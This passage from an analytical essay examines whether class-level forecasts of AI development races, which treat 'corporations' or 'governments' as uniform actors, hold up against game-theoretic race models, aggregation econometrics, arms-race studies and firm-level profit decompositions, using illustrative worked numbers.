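The critical size also changes the effect of policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because those firms can then invest in both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer but not a concentrated one, even if both contain the same kinds of firms.

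Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors consider participants with unusual aims. A public project that puts safety first can improve the outcome, partly because it makes private competitors more cautious. A private firm that convincingly commits to caution can have the same effect. The forecast for the industry then depends on whether it contains such a participant, which cannot be inferred from the number of firms.

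### Unequal capability and luck

The strongest performer always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, as before, but state i now beats state j with probability

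e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. The earlier model is the case where m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that when two states' capabilities are made public, the states compete less if they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless small leads are very decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. They quote Albert Einstein's remark after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

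Given this result, a forecast about "the two powers" depends on the capability gap between them, which their average capability doesn't show. The basic model assumes that both states dislike losing equally. If they didn't, learning that they are close would alarm one state more than the other, and an observer would need to know which. Whether a small lead is enough to settle the race should have an effect that depends less on this assumption, since any state that minds losing has more reason to cut safety when a small lead is decisive.

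Developers can also differ in whom they watch. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), by Theodor Cimpeanu, The Anh Han and their co-authors, simulates developers who copy successful neighbours in a network. When a few developers have far more connections than the rest, the conflict between speed and safety is much milder than in a uniform population, and regulators can move the whole population by influencing a well-connected minority. In these simulations, unequal influence matters even though the developers all want the same thing.

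### Unequal aims

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the players differ mainly in their aims. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions strengthen a player against its rivals, but if any player crosses an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Each player places its own value, π, on winning, relative to a loss of 1 from a catastrophe.

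Because the loosest player alone determines the risk, a player who is more careful gains no safety and only weakens itself. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match the loosest player's, and in any equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising) all the players behave alike. This supports the claim that "corporations will race" whatever the firms privately want. But the level of restriction they share depends only on the player who values winning most, so changes in the other players' preferences don't affect it unless one of them becomes the most eager.

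The average value that players place on winning is a poor guide to the risk in this race. Consider a race with five players in which, as in Polborn's numerical example, each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength and risk rises in proportion to looseness. If four players value winning at 0.02 and one values it at 0.5, the average is 0.116. Polborn's formula for the safest equilibrium gives a 1.8% risk of catastrophe if all five have the average value, but 6.8% for this mix, because the most eager player sets the level for everyone. If all five valued winning at 0.02, the risk would be 0.3%. A survey that accurately reported four of the five firms as cautious would therefore mislead readers about the risk.

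The match is exact only because players spend nothing to loosen restrictions. If they have to pay to advance, as they do when they buy chips, Polborn expects those who care much less about winning to stay behind. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because no player can reduce the risk alone. Decisiveness matters again too. If two players each value winning at 0.1, raising the parameter that rewards strength from 3 to 30 increases the risk in the safest equilibrium from 7% to 42%.

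Polborn's model differs from the others on how the number of competitors affects risk. As long as no player values winning more than they fear catastrophe, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes the safest equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged. With many rivals, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms increase the danger because they divide a fixed pool of resources. Even when competitors are identical, whether adding more makes a race riskier depends on details that class terms such as "corporations" and "governments" leave out.

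### Holding back together

In the models so far, players choose their level of safety once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances by itself at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm is ahead of the safety research. When either firm is ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

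"Pacing" here means advancing no faster than safety research once the firms have caught up with it. If the rate of disaster λ is the same at every point beyond the safe limit, firms that all start at that limit face three possibilities. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Rate of disaster | What equilibrium allows | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
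| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of what happens | Above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Even a forecaster who knows both firms' aims and abilities perfectly can't tell whether they will race or pace without also knowing what they expect of each other. A statement by one chief executive about the other may therefore be more informative than a study of either company's finances.

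Most of Fudenberg and Koh's results assume that the firms earn profits in the same way, but one allows them to differ. In that result, if the disaster rate is at or below the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to a race in which both advance. Suppose the second firm in the example loses less when its rival advances, so that its β is 0.4. The first firm prefers pacing if the disaster rate is at least 0.5, but the second has more to gain from racing and needs a rate of at least 0.8. At a rate of 0.7, a forecaster who averaged the two firms would get a cutoff of 0.65 and conclude that pacing beats racing, but pacing can't last because the second firm still prefers to race.

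Secrecy adds another obstacle. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. With g = 0.5 and six months of secrecy, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive a short lag but not a long one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, these firms are safer when they know about each other's progress, because they can respond to what they learn.

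Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much one laboratory achieves by holding back alone. In the model, three identical laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When they race, each uses 50% of its computing power for this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would reduce the share to 0.06% and the probability to 6%.

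These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories chose 50%. The comparison between one laboratory slowing and all three slowing is more useful. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow only to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Gan expects no slowing from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it lets each company choose its own speed.

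Averaging overstates the risk in Gan's model, whereas it understates the risk in Polborn's. With one laboratory near zero and two at 35%, the average research share is about 23% and the risk is 57%. Three laboratories at 25% each, close to that average, would carry a risk of 66%. Each laboratory in Gan's model adds to the total hazard, and its hazard rises steeply with the first few percent of research and more slowly after that. A single very cautious laboratory therefore lowers the risk more than the average suggests. In Polborn's model it would not lower the risk at all, because the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone.

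Gan's equilibrium also depends on the laboratories being identical, and the paper notes that unequal conduct could change the results. UChicago Harris reports that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. But Gan finds that when one of three laboratories shows a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving laboratory keeps anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up. To predict how companies will respond to a cautious rival, one therefore has to estimate what they think winning is worth.

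### When one firm decides the outcome

How much averaging distorts a forecast depends on how the firms' choices combine to produce the event being forecast. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three ways that individual contributions can combine to provide a public good, one that benefits everyone. If the residents of an island each build a section of the sea wall, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the lowest section determines whether the island floods. Defence against an incoming missile is a best-shot good if each resident fires at it and one accurate shot protects them all. Ordinary public goods depend on the total that people contribute.

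Polborn treats caution about a dangerous technology as a weakest-link good, because the least careful developer determines everyone's risk. Hirshleifer had found that people provide considerably more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good. Polborn finds much less reason for optimism in a race, because a careful developer also loses ground to its rivals. Hirshleifer's example, an island where each resident builds part of the sea wall, doesn't have this problem, because nobody gains an advantage over the neighbours by building a low wall.

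Different outcomes in a technology race depend on the players in different ways. An industry's spending on chips is the sum of what its companies spend. The date when somebody first builds a particular system depends on the fastest developer, and a pause that collapses when anyone refuses depends on the least willing player.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two industries each have five firms that act independently, and the average chance that a firm makes a reckless release this year is 10%. In the first industry, every firm has a 10% chance. In the second, four firms have a 2% chance each and the fifth has a 42% chance. The last row concerns a separate decision, whether to join a pause that needs all five firms. Average willingness to join is 80% in both industries, but in the first every firm is at 80%, while in the second four are at 98% and one is at 8%.

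| Outcome | All firms alike | One firm different |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of reckless releases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one reckless release | 41% | 46.5% |
| At least one, after removing a typical firm | 34% | 45% |
| At least one, after removing the riskiest firm | 34% | 8% |
| All five join the pause | 33% | 7% |

The chance of at least one release is one minus the chance that every firm holds back. For five firms at 10%, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For the unequal firms, it is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.58, or 46.5%. The average is all a forecaster needs to predict the expected number of releases, and it gives a good approximation of the chance that there will be any. With five independent firms averaging 10%, that chance is always between 41% and 50%, however much the firms differ.

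If the five firms' average willingness to join the pause is 80%, the chance that all five join is at most 33%, and it is zero if one firm will never agree. Using the average here worsens the expected Brier score by 0.003 for the release and by 0.064 for the pause. The same person with the same information can therefore make a good class forecast of a race but a very poor one of an agreement to end it.

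Averages also give wrong predictions about the effects of interventions, as they did with the cap on computing power. In the unequal industry, a regulator who closes a careful firm reduces the chance of a reckless release by about one percentage point, while closing the risky firm reduces it by 39 points. Someone who knows only the average would predict a fall of 7 points in either case.

### The most optimistic judge

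Firms can produce a reckless release even when they have the same aims and are equally careful. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people who want to do good each decide whether to take an action that any of them could take alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each judges the action's value with some error, so an action that is harmful on balance will still happen if even one of them overestimates its value enough.

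Suppose that a release is truly worth −1, that each firm's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and that a firm releases when its estimate is above zero. One firm alone will release 16% of the time. With five firms making independent errors, at least one will release 58% of the time. The chance of a release rises with the number of firms, even if none of them is greedy or in a hurry.

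A forecast based on the curse, like Alchian's forecast about wages, holds for the group and not for any particular firm. Studying stated values wouldn't show which firms will release, because the firms all state the same ones.

### What correlation changes

The five firms above acted independently, but real firms rarely do. They read the same research, raise money from the same investors and watch each other's launches. Suppose a single pressure, such as an investment boom, drives all five, and each firm makes a reckless release when the pressure passes that firm's limit. If the firms are all alike, with a 10% chance each, they either all release or all hold back, so the chance of at least one release is 10% instead of 41%. For the unequal firms, the chance is 42%, the riskiest firm's probability. The gap between the two industries therefore grows from 5.5 percentage points to 32.

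The same is true of the pause. If one common pressure decides whether firms join, five firms that each have an 80% chance of joining will all join 80% of the time, but the unequal firms will all join only 8% of the time. Because correlated firms move together, identical ones are easier to treat as one, but in these examples correlation makes the class average a worse guide to unequal ones.

The source of the correlation also matters. If one firm's release provokes others, the number of releases goes up, but the chance of at least one stays the same. A player's willingness to pause may depend heavily on whether others will join, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Multiplying the players' separate probabilities of pausing would then understate the chance of agreement, perhaps by a lot.

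Similar technologies can even make firms act differently. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it first. The firm that deploys first gains a larger share of the market. If one system is safe, a similar one is more likely to be safe too, so there is more likely to be a market worth capturing early. This makes premature deployment more likely. But a firm can also learn from its rival's deployment whether its own similar system is safe, so if private testing is unreliable, it may prefer to let the rival take the risk. When the two systems are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, one firm may deploy while the other waits, or neither may deploy, even if they would earn more in total by both deploying.

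## Forecasting tests: totals against their parts

A forecaster can predict a sum, such as an industry's spending, by fitting one equation to the total, or by fitting an equation to each firm and adding up the predictions. The second method seems bound to be more accurate because it uses more information. In *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, Zellner (2009) quotes the economists Orcutt and Rivlin, who thought it obvious that detailed data contain more information than the same data added together. He also quotes Robert Solow, who called the belief in disaggregation one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices".

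### Eight corporations

Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches challenged this belief in 1960 in an article called *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* Their company data came from Grunfeld's doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago. Kleiber and Zeileis (2010), in *The Grunfeld Data at 50*, trace what happened to the data afterwards. The thesis covers 11 large American corporations from 1935 to 1954, and the 1960 article used eight of them: General Motors, General Electric, US Steel, Goodyear, Atlantic Refining, Union Oil, Diamond Match and American Steel Foundries. The equation for each firm was

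I = a + bF + cK

where I is the firm's investment in a year, F is its market value and K is its stock of plant and equipment. When Kleiber and Zeileis estimated the equation for General Motors, b was 0.119 and c was 0.371. With the same plant, an extra $1 million of market value therefore went with about $119,000 more investment. The equation explained 92% of the variation in the company's investment.

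Grunfeld and Griliches also fitted an equation to the totals for all eight firms, and it explained more of the variation in total investment than the eight single-firm equations combined. Zellner notes that they reported two such cases and spent much of the article trying to explain why their results contradicted a theorem by the econometrician Henri Theil.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of forecasting. It measures how well the equations fit past years, which favoured the single equation because its coefficients were chosen to match the total, while the firm equations' coefficients were chosen to match each firm. The data are also doubtful. Kleiber and Zeileis could not reproduce the aggregate equation in Grunfeld's thesis, even from his printed totals for the eight firms, which don't match the sum of his firm figures. They suspect that the General Motors data he used differed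 from those he printed. The study is therefore better evidence that a single equation can outperform separate firm equations than of how often it does.

### Which errors cancel

Totals are often easier to predict than their parts because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Suppose each of five firms spends 100, and a forecaster's typical error for each firm is 10. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the total is √5 × 10, or about 22, which is 4.5% of 500. If all five errors always go in the same direction, the error for the total is 50, or 10%, the same percentage as for each firm.

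| Five firms with total spending of 500, each forecast 10% off | Typical error in the total | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal firms, independent errors | 22 | 4.5% |
| Equal firms, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| Equal firms, errors that move together | 50 | 10% |
| One firm of 300 and four of 50, independent errors | 32 | 6.3% |

If the correlation is 0.5, adding more equal firms never brings the error below about 7% of the total. In a technology race, a surprise such as a chip shortage or a stock-market crash would affect every developer's spending at once, so forecasts for different developers would often be wrong in the same direction.

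Cancellation doesn't explain Grunfeld and Griliches's result, however, because errors also cancel when a forecaster adds up firm-by-firm predictions. The single equation can predict better only if something is wrong with the firm equations. They may leave out something that affects every firm. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, gives the example of an industry's prospects, which influence how much each firm expects to sell and so how much it invests. Aigner and Goldfeld, whom Pakes also discusses, thought the explanatory variable itself was more likely to be at fault.

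An invented example combines these two explanations. Five firms set their spending according to the industry's outlook. The forecaster can't observe the outlook, but he sees each firm's share price, which reflects both the outlook and the firm's own news. That news varies twice as much as the outlook does, so most movements in a firm's share price have nothing to do with its spending, and an equation fitted to that firm puts little weight on the price. If the outlook improves enough for each firm to spend 10 more, total spending rises by 50, but the five firm equations together predict an average rise of 10. When the forecaster adds up the share prices, the firms' own news partly cancels, so an equation fitted to the totals predicts an average rise of about 28. Over many years, the equation for the totals explains 56% of the variation in total spending, while the sum of the firm equations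 explains 33%.

The forecaster could fix the firm equations by adding the industry's total share value to each. In this example, the firm equations would then do as well as the single equation, and they would do better if the firms also differed in relevant ways. This supports Zellner's view that detailed data should help with prediction. He also thought that Theil's work on the bias in equations fitted to totals should disturb anyone who relies on those equations alone. A forecaster who studies one AI company closely but ignores the state of the industry may still do worse than someone who looks only at the industry.

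Forecasters rarely have data on every firm. Kuh and Welsch (1976), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, worked out when equations fitted to totals give precise estimates. In a 1974 draft, Welsch and Kuh conclude that totals offer little advantage if one has data on nearly all the firms, but can be better than data on a small part of the group. Estimates from totals are more precise when the firms' circumstances rise and fall together, because the total then varies enough for its effects to be visible. The gain in precision is limited when a few firms make up a large share of the total, as they do in most industries. Welsch and Kuh also warn that strong dependence between the firms in an oligopoly could violate their assumptions. Both problems apply to frontier AI development, where a handful of companies watch each other.

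### When the total wins and when it loses

Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, improved on Grunfeld and Griliches's way of choosing between the two methods. Their version allows for errors in different parts of the economy to be related, and for equations that don't all have the same form. The first change matters because the error in a sum depends on how its parts move together. For two firms,

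variance of the total error = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁₂

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two firms' errors and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive if the errors tend to go the same way.

Pesaran and colleagues also tested for "perfect aggregation", which means that nothing is lost by using totals. It can hold either because every member responds in the same way or because the make-up of the group stays constant. The two firms in the subsidy example respond very differently, but if they always shared extra money equally, an equation for their total would work until the split changed. The second condition is hard to rely on in races, because the leading firms change and new ones enter.

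They applied these methods to employment in 40 British industries and firmly rejected perfect aggregation, both for the 23 manufacturing industries and for all 40. Their criterion still slightly favoured the single equation for manufacturing, though it strongly favoured separate equations for all 40 industries. The most likely reason is that manufacturers resemble each other more than they resemble farms or banks. The manufacturing result matters more for the use of class terms, because it shows that a class can fail a strict test of uniformity and still be a good unit for predicting its total.

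Other research also gives mixed results. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2020) cites work in which forecasters predicted inflation better by forecasting the components of the consumption basket and combining the results. It also cites a 2003 study in which adding up forecasts for each country predicted euro-area inflation more accurately than forecasting the area directly. But *Towards forecast techniques for business analysts of large commercial data sets* (2020) reports that each approach has sometimes been more accurate than the other, and that starting from the total may be better when the detailed data are noisy.

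The choice of unit may not be the forecaster's main problem. *Does Consistent Aggregation Really Matter?*, a study in agricultural economics, found that using totals caused errors of inference, but these were small compared with the errors from choosing the wrong form of equation or ignoring how the data behave over time. If AI spending doubles each year, a forecaster who assumes it grows by a fixed amount will be badly wrong whether he forecasts the total or each company separately.

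The number of members matters too. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) compares the two methods for the euro area and gives a theoretical limit on a single equation's error. One part of that limit shrinks as the number of countries grows, and another shrinks with both the number of countries and the length of the record. A dataset of half a dozen AI developers with a few years of accounts would be small in both respects.

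### How fast a group responds

A forecast can be right about where a group will end up but wrong about when. Gordon (1992), in *Costs of Adjustment, the Aggregation Problem and Investment*, examined the use of one representative firm to model many different firms that find it costly to change their capital stock. This misrepresentation makes the group's capital appear insensitive to the cost of using it, and makes the predicted responses to shocks considerably slower than the real ones.

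An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a new technology makes every firm want more computing power. Each year, half of the firms close 80% of the remaining gap between what they have and what they want, and the other half close 20%. The industry as a whole closes half the gap in the first year, and the quick firms account for four-fifths of that. After five years, 16% of the gap remains, nearly all of it at the slow firms. An economist who models the industry as one firm that closes a constant share of its remaining gap each year would have to set that share at 30% to match the five-year result. The model would then predict that 30% of the gap closes in the first year, when the true figure is 50%.

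Using the average speed doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that closed half its gap every year would have only 3% left after five years, compared with the industry's 16%. *Aggregation in large dynamic panels* (Pesaran and Chudik, 2014) describes an extreme version of this effect, which the economist Clive Granger discovered. The effects of a shock may fade quickly for each member but last much longer in the total. In a race, a forecaster who relies on a typical company may therefore expect too little change in the first months and too much later.

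### Relations between groups and relations within them

The ecological fallacy is assuming that a relation found between groups also holds for their members. The sociologist W. S. Robinson described it in 1950, using the American census of 1930. Immigrants were less literate than other Americans, but states with more immigrants had higher literacy because immigrants had tended to settle where the rest of the population was more literate.

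Pakes found a large difference of this kind, though not a reversal, in American manufacturers' research spending. Pakes examined how a firm's research intensity (its research spending relative to its output) related to its past growth, first among the firms in each of four industries and then among the four industry averages.

| What Pakes compared | Observations | Growth coefficient | Variation explained by growth |
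|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in industry 1 | 110 | 3.9 | 3% |
| Firms in industry 2 | 187 | 2.2 | 2% |
| Firms in industry 3 | 102 | 5.6 | 3% |
| Firms in industry 4 | 34 | 5.6 | 4% |
| Averages of the four industries | 4 | 107.3 | 99% |

Four points can fall close to a line by luck, so the 99% is less impressive than it looks. But the gap between the coefficients is too large to be sampling error. The differences among the four industries' own coefficients were well within what chance would produce. Firms in all four responded to growth in about the same way, so differences in their responses can't explain the much stronger relation between the industry averages.

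Pakes's explanation is that all firms in an industry are affected by a shared factor that is related to the industry's growth. Suppose β is the effect of a firm's own growth, and γ is the change in the shared factor that goes with a change in the industry's average growth. Comparing firms within an industry then gives β, while comparing industries gives β + γ. The pooled estimate of β is about 4, so γ must be about 103. New scientific opportunities could be such a factor, since they would encourage research and growth throughout an industry.

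A forecaster can therefore expect a fast-growing industry to do a lot of research, but has little reason to expect its fastest-growing firm to do the most. The claim that "corporations in growing markets invest heavily in research" may be true of markets as a whole without helping a forecaster identify which companies do so.

The reverse mistake is to assume that a whole group can do what one member can. In Pakes's example from elementary economics, one industry can obtain more workers and materials by paying more, because it draws them away from other industries. The economy as a whole gets much less from higher offers, because its resources are limited. Similarly, an AI company that raises salaries may double its research staff in a year by hiring from its rivals, but all the companies together can't double the number of experienced researchers that way.

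### Arms races and defence budgets

Governments' military spending gives a more direct test of the unitary-actor assumption, because political scientists have models that use it and models that don't. The best-known model of an arms race comes from the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson. In a yearly version, a state's spending next year is

x′ = x + ky − ax + g

Here x is the state's spending this year and y is its rival's. The number k measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, a measures how much the burden of its own spending restrains it, and g stands for grievances or ambitions that don't depend on the rival's spending. The equation describes how a whole state reacts and has no terms for its departments or parties.

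Suppose both states have k = 0.3, a = 0.5 and g = 20. Their spending settles at 100 each. If one becomes more reactive and its k rises to 0.4, its spending settles at 138 and its rival's at 123, although the rival's k, a and g haven't changed. If k is greater than a for both states, their spending rises without limit.

Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky instead modelled budgets as the result of habits in government departments and Congress, without including foreign enemies. In the simplest form of their model, a department asks for last year's money plus a customary increase, and Congress makes a customary cut. If the department asks for 8% more and Congress cuts the request by 4%, the budget rises by about 3.7% a year.

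Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, forecast annual US defence spending from 1954 to 1973 with two models, one treating the US as a single actor responding to the Soviet Union and the other representing the budget process within its government. The models were indistinguishable in accuracy from each other and from a naive forecast, a simple prediction such as "next year as this year" that a model must beat to be worth using. Treating the US as a single actor therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but modelling its rivalry with the Soviet Union didn't improve on the naive forecast. Both models start from last year's spending, which probably explains much of the similarity. Because they were equally accurate, we can't determine from their forecasts whether fear of the Soviet Union or budgetary habit drove American spending.

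Böhmelt and Bove (2014), in *Forecasting military expenditure*, ran a larger test with data on 141 countries from 1952 to 2000. They used 11 variables, including a country's past military spending, the size of its economy, how democratic it was, and the spending of its enemies and allies. They randomly divided the data into four parts, used three to estimate the model and tested it on the fourth. They measured its accuracy with Theil's U:

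U = √(sum of the model's squared errors / sum of the naive forecast's squared errors)

A model with a U below 1 beats the forecast of no change. Böhmelt and Bove then removed one variable at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

| Variables in the model | Theil's U |
|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.968 |
| Without enemies' spending | 0.969 |
| Without the measure of democracy | 0.970 |
| Without the size of the economy | 0.982 |
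| Without the country's own past spending | 3.029 |

With all 11 variables, the model's typical error was only about 3% smaller than the naive forecast's. Removing past spending tripled the model's error. Removing the five weakest variables, which included the number of a country's allies and how much they spent, improved the forecasts very slightly. The test was also easier than real forecasting because Böhmelt and Bove divided the data at random, so the model could use a country's figures for 1971 to help predict 1970.

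Enemies' spending adds little to the forecasts, but states may still respond to it. If Böhmelt and Bove's coefficients are causal, a lasting 10% increase in enemies' spending raises a country's own spending by only about 0.4% in the first year, but eventually by more than 5%, because each year's budget builds on the last. Racing can matter a great deal over decades but barely help predict next year's budget, because last year's budget already includes most of the response to earlier threats.

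Forecasting from past spending, which has worked well, is a middle option between broad terms and detailed studies. Predicting that a country will spend next year what it spent this year accounts for differences between countries, but requires no knowledge of the country's ministries, parties or generals. The equivalent for an AI company is to predict that it will spend about what it spent last year, adjusted for the industry's growth. A forecaster who has tried neither this nor the class average can't tell whether studying the company's board has improved his predictions.

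### Budgets and single decisions

Forecasts based on past spending are least useful when conditions suddenly change. Böhmelt and Bove's model missed the military build-up just after the Korean War and overestimated the peak near the end of the Cold War, even though both periods were in the data used to estimate it. A transformative technology could cause larger breaks, and a forecaster would have no earlier cases from which to estimate the response.

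The records for AI developers are also much shorter. Grunfeld had 20 years of figures for each company and needed to estimate three numbers per equation. With four years of accounts for each of five AI developers, a separate equation for each company would have only four observations from which to estimate three numbers. A forecaster could combine all 20 observations in a single equation, but only by assuming that the companies respond in the same way.

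Many of the most important decisions in a race are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a company releases a model or a government takes control of a laboratory. A 5% error in a spending forecast may do little harm, and one company's shortfall can offset another's excess, but an error about a single yes-or-no decision has nothing to offset it. The naive forecast of "no change" also helps little. If a government has a 5% chance each year of taking over a laboratory, that forecast will be right in 19 years out of 20 on average, but it will give no warning of the takeover.

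## Company statistics: how alike firms are and whether they react to rivals

AI developers have only a few years of accounts, but economists have decades of figures for thousands of other companies. They have used them to study how much companies in an industry have in common, and whether a company changes its plans when a rival does. If drug companies are much alike and respond to each other in the same way, knowing that a company is a drug company gives a forecaster most of what they need. Otherwise the forecaster also needs to know which company it is, or where it stands in the race.

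### Industry, parent company and business

The usual way to measure likeness is variance decomposition, which splits the differences in profit between businesses into shares due to the industry, the parent company and the individual business. The last two differ because one parent can own businesses in many industries. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, owns a railway, an insurance business and a power business. Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, sets out the standard equation, which in words is

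profit = overall average + year + industry + parent company + business + luck

Suppose the average return on assets is 10% and a particular railway earns 14%. The 4-point difference might be made up of five terms: the year was good for everyone (+1), railways usually do well (+2), its parent company's businesses do slightly badly (−1), this railway usually beats other railways (+4) and it had some bad luck (−2). Economists estimate these terms for thousands of businesses and calculate how much each one varies. If railways, insurers and power companies all earn about the same on average, the industry term varies little, so knowing a company's industry barely helps to predict its profit.

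Richard Schmalensee began the modern debate in 1985 with a study of American manufacturers, in which industry mattered most. Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, used similar data and concluded that the individual business mattered far more. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, then studied a wider range of American companies. Bowman and Helfat (2001), in *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?*, collected the estimates:

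| Study | Years of data | Industry | Parent company | Individual business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalensee | 1975 | 19.5% | None found | 0.6% (market share only) |
| Rumelt, main sample | 1974–1977 | 7.3% | 0% | 47.2% |
| McGahan and Porter | 1981–1994 | 18.7% | 4.3% | 31.7% |

Schmalensee had data for only one year, so he couldn't tell a business that is always profitable from one that had a lucky year. He used market share to stand for whatever was special about each business, and it explained almost nothing. Rumelt had four years of data and could separate lasting differences from passing ones. Besides the 7.3% in the table, which is the lasting industry effect, he attributed 8.9% to industry conditions that changed from year to year. Together they come to about 16%, close to Schmalensee's result. Only the lasting effect helps someone who knows a company's industry but not what kind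 of year that industry will have.

McGahan and Porter found a larger industry share partly because their sample was wider, as industry mattered less in manufacturing than elsewhere in their data. Many replications followed, and Wang and Coff (2022) suggest in *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters* that some scholars may have been hoping for a different answer. Vanneste pooled 18 samples and put the shares at 8% for industry, 14% for parent company and 36% for the individual business.

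These shares imply that a forecaster who knew each industry's true average would have a typical error about 4% smaller than one who predicted the overall average for every business. Knowing each business's own long-run average would make the error about 35% smaller than that same baseline. So knowing the business improves forecasts much more than knowing its industry, and the forecaster needs only the business's past results to do this.

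The share of variation that industry explains also depends on how narrowly an industry is defined. In a study by Chang and Singh, reported by Bowman and Helfat, industry explained 1.6% of the variation in market share under broad definitions and 19.4% under narrower ones. "Technology companies" may therefore be too broad a class for forecasting, even if "companies that train frontier models" is a good one.

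Small samples can also make industry look more important than it is. Some of the studies measure importance by the raw percentage of variation that industry averages explain. Vanneste simulated an economy in which industry and business mattered equally. With two businesses in each industry, industry seemed to explain 51% of the variation and business 19%. With 167 in each, the figures were 33% and 38%. An average of only two businesses reflects much of what is peculiar to each, and this method counts all of that as an industry effect. An estimate of how much "the AI industry" explains could be inflated in the same way if it is based on half a dozen developers.

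### Who is in charge

Bowman and Helfat also summarise older studies that estimated how much of the variation in profit is associated with the chief executive. Lieberson and O'Connor, using 167 companies from 1946 to 1965, attributed 14.5% of the differences in return on sales to the chief executive, 22.6% to the company and 28.5% to the industry. The chief executive's share was 8.7% in Weiner's study of 193 manufacturers and 5.7% in Thomas's study of 12 British retailers.

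These three studies attributed to the chief executive only what the other factors left unexplained. Weiner and Mahoney described companies by characteristics such as size and debt, instead of giving each its own average, and attributed 43.9% to the chief executive. The choice of method matters a good deal for companies run by their founders. If one person has led a company for the whole period, his influence on its profits can't be distinguished from a fixed feature of the company, so the stricter method, which uses company averages, attributes none of it to him.

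Chance can also produce an apparent leadership effect. Weiner's companies had an average of 2.8 chief executives over 19 years. Even if a company's good and bad years were entirely random, its average profit would differ from one chief executive to the next. By a rough calculation, chance alone would make chief executives appear to account for about 3% of the total variation, more than a third of what Weiner found. Bowman and Helfat add that a "leadership" effect can come from anything in the company that coincided with a chief executive's time in office.

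A more basic problem with using these studies to predict behaviour is that they all measure profit. If two drug companies run the same research programme at the same speed, their profits will still differ widely, because only the first to finish gets the patent. Two other companies may earn the same return even though one spends heavily on research and the other on advertising. A forecaster who wants to know whether companies will race needs figures on what they do.

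### Investment that moves together

Companies in the same industry tend to invest at the same time. Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, studied more than 6,000 American public companies from 1996 to 2011 and found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 between a company's capital investment and that of its product-market peers. Yet industry explained only a little over 10% of the variation in investment, so most of the differences are between companies in the same industry or between years. Pakes's comparison of firms within industries also left most of the differences in research intensity unexplained.

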